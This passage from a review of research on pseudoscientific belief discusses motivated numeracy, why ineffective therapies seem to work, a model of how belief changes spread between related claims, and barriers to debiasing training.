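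The cream seems to have done harm, since only 75 percent of users got better (223 of 298), compared with 84 percent of the others (107 of 128). It looks good if you consider only the large number of users who recovered. The woman with the cold needs the same comparison of recovery rates. People who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to get the cream problem right.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned concealed handguns. They were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, by 45 percentage points among the highly numerate and 25 points among the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, checking the figures more carefully when the obvious answer was one they disliked.

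Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Nurse and Grant (2020) found the same pattern in Australia with figures on climate change. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people favoured welcome answers, but did not find that numerate people did so more than others. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large, nationally representative American sample on five political issues. People again did better when the answer suited their politics, but numerate people were more accurate whether or not they liked the result. This is the strongest of the replications, and it suggests that numerical skill helps even when people have a reason to misuse it.

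The surveys on pseudoscience also count against the idea that reasoning skill mostly entrenches belief, because good reasoners usually believe somewhat less than others do. In Ståhl and van Prooijen's first study, even among people who cared less about having well-founded beliefs, better reasoners did not believe more than worse ones. People who lack that motivation therefore seem more likely to leave their skill unused than to use it to defend their beliefs.

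### Beliefs that rest on feeling better

A person may go on using a practice because it seems to work for her, whatever she thinks of the theory behind it. Lilienfeld, Ritschel and colleagues (2014), in *Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work*, list 26 reasons why therapists and clients can see a benefit that the therapy did not cause. They fall into three groups, which apply equally well to someone who comes home from a healing retreat convinced that it has cured her stress:

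- **She has not changed but thinks she has.** She may remember her earlier stress as worse than it was, or want to believe that the money was well spent.
- **She has changed for reasons unrelated to the retreat.** People often book a retreat at a low point, and many would have recovered anyway.
- **She has changed because of something any retreat would offer.** Rest, attention and the hope of improvement may have helped her, whether or not the healer's theory is true.

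People can believe that a program has improved them even when it has no measurable effect. Conway and Ross (1984) randomly assigned students to a study skills course or a waiting list. Students who took the course later remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time, so they believed they had improved, although their grades were no better. Greenwald and colleagues (1991) had volunteers listen for a month to commercial tapes, some of them mislabeled, that supposedly contained hidden messages to improve memory or self-esteem. The messages had no detectable effect, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

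Lessons about comparison groups address all three kinds of error, but someone who has been on the retreat may not see why she should apply them. She may be right that the week did her good, as in the third group of effects. A course could convince her that nobody can cleanse her energy and still give her no reason to cancel next year's booking. If such experiences keep people attached to a practice, training should change what they say about the theory behind it more than whether they keep it up.

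Some indirect evidence supports this. Refutation texts changed beliefs but had no detectable effect on attitudes, and most trained students in East Africa still relied on personal experience when deciding whether to follow health advice. But both findings are based on what people wrote, and neither study compared a change in belief with a change in use.

People can also keep a belief because it gives them comfort and company. Someone who gives up a spiritual practice may lose the friends she made through it, and some of the East African students got into arguments with their parents over herbal remedies. Dwyer describes a model by Sternberg and Hayes (2025) in which people love or hate ideas somewhat as they love or hate other people, and these feelings affect how critically they think. The model is a plausible explanation for why an argument may fail to persuade someone, but experiments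 would have to show how much of the weak transfer it explains.

### How a change in one belief spreads

People who believe one pseudoscientific claim tend to believe others, so doubt about one might spread to the rest. García-Arch, Ballestero-Arnau and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical model of this process in *Anchored and Propagated Updating Within Pseudoscientific Belief Systems*. They asked 300 Americans to rate 20 pseudoscientific statements from 1 to 7. One statement was that Reiki, in which a healer holds her hands near the patient, can cure illness. After some simple arithmetic problems, participants rated the statements again, and this time they saw the average rating from an earlier sample of 510 Americans after each answer.

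The model combines two processes. In the first, a surprise about one statement changes what a person expects for related statements:

propagated value = starting expectation + sum of (learning rate × earlier surprise × correlation between the two statements)

A surprise is the difference between the average shown on the screen and the value the model had predicted. The correlations come from the earlier sample. In the second process, the person's initial belief holds the change back:

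new rating = *γ* × initial belief + (1 − *γ*) × propagated value

The anchoring weight *γ* (gamma) ranges from 0, where people's initial ratings would have no direct influence, to 1, where people would repeat those ratings. The average was 0.73, so initial belief counted more than two and a half times as much as everything else combined. This model best described about 84 percent of participants, and a model with no learning best described most of the others.

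A surprise about one statement may do little to change a participant's ratings of others. Suppose the average rating for Reiki turns out to be two points lower than the model predicted for a participant, and belief in Reiki correlates at 0.5 with belief in homeopathy. With the average learning rate of about 0.3, the propagated value for homeopathy falls by 0.3 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.3 points. After anchoring, her rating falls by only 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.08 points. Surprises about other statements would add to this, but each effect would be similarly small.

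These figures describe how people respond to learning what other Americans believe, not how they respond to evidence. The average shown to participants was about 3.7, close to the middle of the scale, so a sceptic who rated a statement at 2 would have moved towards belief. García-Arch and colleagues also had no group that rated the statements twice without feedback, and they did not check whether the changes lasted. An anchoring weight of 0.73 could be much too high or too low for someone who has spent a semester examining evidence.

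The model could still explain why belief also fell on topics that the Fresno teachers had not covered. Students may have come to doubt a claim because it resembled one criticised in class, without reasoning any better. If so, belief should have fallen most for the uncovered claims where belief correlated most strongly with belief in covered claims at the start of the course. If students had learned to judge evidence, the fall should have depended more on how weak the evidence for each claim was, and belief in true claims should not have fallen.

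A common cause, such as a general readiness to trust intuition, could also explain why people who believe one of these claims tend to believe the others. If so, correcting single beliefs may have only a temporary effect, as García-Arch and colleagues acknowledge. Gray's students had regained more than half of their lost belief a year later. This is consistent with a common cause, but a simpler explanation is that they forgot what he had taught them.

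### The barriers listed in 2009

In 2009, Lilienfeld and colleagues listed six barriers to debiasing. They were mainly concerned with confirmation bias and political or religious extremism, but most of the barriers also apply to pseudoscience. The table compares their list with later findings.

| Barrier | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| People do not think they are biased | A larger blind spot went with smaller gains from training, but Spanish trainee teachers did not need to be fooled first |
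| People see no personal benefit in training | Payment for accuracy did not reduce causal illusions; caring about evidence may help people use their skill |
| Skills stay tied to the lesson or fade | Gains on similar tests lasted at least a year in Florida and East Africa; few studies tested unfamiliar situations |
| Results depend on ability, personality or culture | Teaching with counts helped numerate people most; comparisons of the same training across cultures are rare |
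| Training may backfire | One workshop made students doubt an effective drug, and a few East African pupils took false examples for true |
| Emotion sustains the belief | Largely untested in studies of bias training |

The third barrier has received the most attention. In 2009 it was unclear whether debiasing could last at all, and Lilienfeld and colleagues asked whether it might have to be repeated, much as people with diabetes have to keep taking insulin. From later follow-ups, we know much more about how long the effects last than about whether they carry over to new situations.

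Lilienfeld and colleagues also suggested booster sessions. Maertens and colleagues (2025) tested boosters for inoculation against misinformation in five experiments with 11,759 people. The effects of texts and videos could last for a month, and boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the effects last longer. Forgetting therefore seems to be part of the problem, and it is easier to fix than most of the other causes. A short yearly reminder would cost a school very little, and researchers could test it by sending it to a random half of the students who have taken a course.
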